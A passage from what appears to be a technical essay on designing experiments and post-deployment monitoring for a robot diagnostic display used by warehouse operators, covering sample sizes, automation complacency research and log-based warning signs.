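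Repeated trials reduce that number, but six answers from one person tell researchers less than one answer each from six people, because some people are better at diagnosis than others. If $m$ is the number of faults per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's answers, the requirement becomes

$$n_m=93\cdot\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}$$

The table assumes $\rho=0.2$ where people give several answers.

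| Comparison | People per group |
|---|---|
| 50% to 70%, one answer each | 93 |
| 50% to 60%, one answer each | 388 |
| 50% to 70%, one answer each, with a stricter level to allow for three comparisons | 125 |
| 50% to 70%, six faults each | 31 |
| 50% to 70%, twelve faults each | 25 |

Going from six faults to twelve reduces the required size of each group by only six people. Researchers need a pilot study to estimate the correlation, and they should vary the recordings so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually easy shelf.

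Small groups also limit what researchers can conclude from a null result. Manzey and colleagues compared three versions of their aid, with 14 students using each, and found no significant difference in how many followed the wrong diagnosis. With groups that small and one answer per student, a study can reliably detect only a very large difference, such as about 50% versus 95%.

### Why many failures make people alert

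Six faults in 60 requests may be far more than an operator sees in an ordinary hour, and people change their behaviour after seeing an aid fail. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that failures affected people's trust and checking more than correct recommendations did. By the fifth fault, participants may be checking everything, so the test would make the display look safer than it would be on a shift with few faults.

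Seeing an aid fail may make people warier only of that kind of failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, gave some of their 24 participants training in which the alarm system missed faults. Those participants later relied less on the alarm, but they were no less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Likewise, warehouse operators who have seen the display miss a fault might still believe it when it marks the wrong part.

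As a precaution, experimenters can randomize which fault comes first and analyse each person's first fault separately. But with 31 people per group, the first faults alone could reliably reveal only a rise from 50% to about 83% or more. If the main worry is how operators respond to a rare confident error, it is better to recruit 93 people per group and give each person one such error after a long run of correct readings.

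### Monitoring the display after deployment

Even a long laboratory session can't reproduce months of work in which the display is nearly always right. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Engineers therefore need to keep monitoring experienced operators.

Ordinary success figures can hide a wrong diagnosis, as in this invented log:

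| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:14:02 | Robot stops and sends a request; the screen shows "carton 94%" and a small position ellipse |
| 10:14:09 | Operator outlines the carton |
| 10:14:31 | Pick succeeds and the operator hands back control |
| 10:15:20 | Robot stops near a rack upright and sends another request |
| 10:15:52 | A second operator moves the robot's map position by 0.4 m |

A dashboard that counts completed requests would record two successes, one taking 29 seconds and the other 32. Engineers can see that the first action was wrong after a high-confidence reading only by linking the two events. The log therefore has to store what the screen displayed, the software version, each operator action and the confirmed cause.

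| Warning sign | How to find it in the logs | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Operators ignore flags | A falling share of flags after which they open the marked view within 30 seconds | Whether most of the flags are false |
| Operators spend too long on the panel | A longer time between opening the panel and the first action, with no more correct first actions | Whether the faults have become harder |
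| High confidence misleads operators | More wrong first actions after high readings than after low ones for the same kind of fault | Whether the confidence figures are still calibrated |
| The display misses faults | Wrong cartons at the packing desk from picks with no flag | Whether stock or packaging has changed |

Operators can have the panel open without looking at it. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked pilots' gaze in simulated drone flights to study their attention (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*). A warehouse could track operators' gaze for a few shifts, with their consent, to check how often they look at the panel when the window records show it open.

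Engineers also have to establish the true causes, which they could do by investigating 50 randomly chosen takeovers a month, including some that seemed to go well. If operators chose the right first action in 70% of them, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, so one bad month wouldn't prove much. Engineers should also investigate every injury or near miss, but keep those cases out of the random sample.

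Engineers could check whether the marks still help by hiding them in a small random share of requests where the robot has stopped safely, then comparing operators' first actions with and without them. Operators who depend on the marks may do worse without them than people who never had them, as the aviation test suggests. The comparison would then exaggerate the display's benefit, but it would also show how badly operators would cope if the display stopped working.
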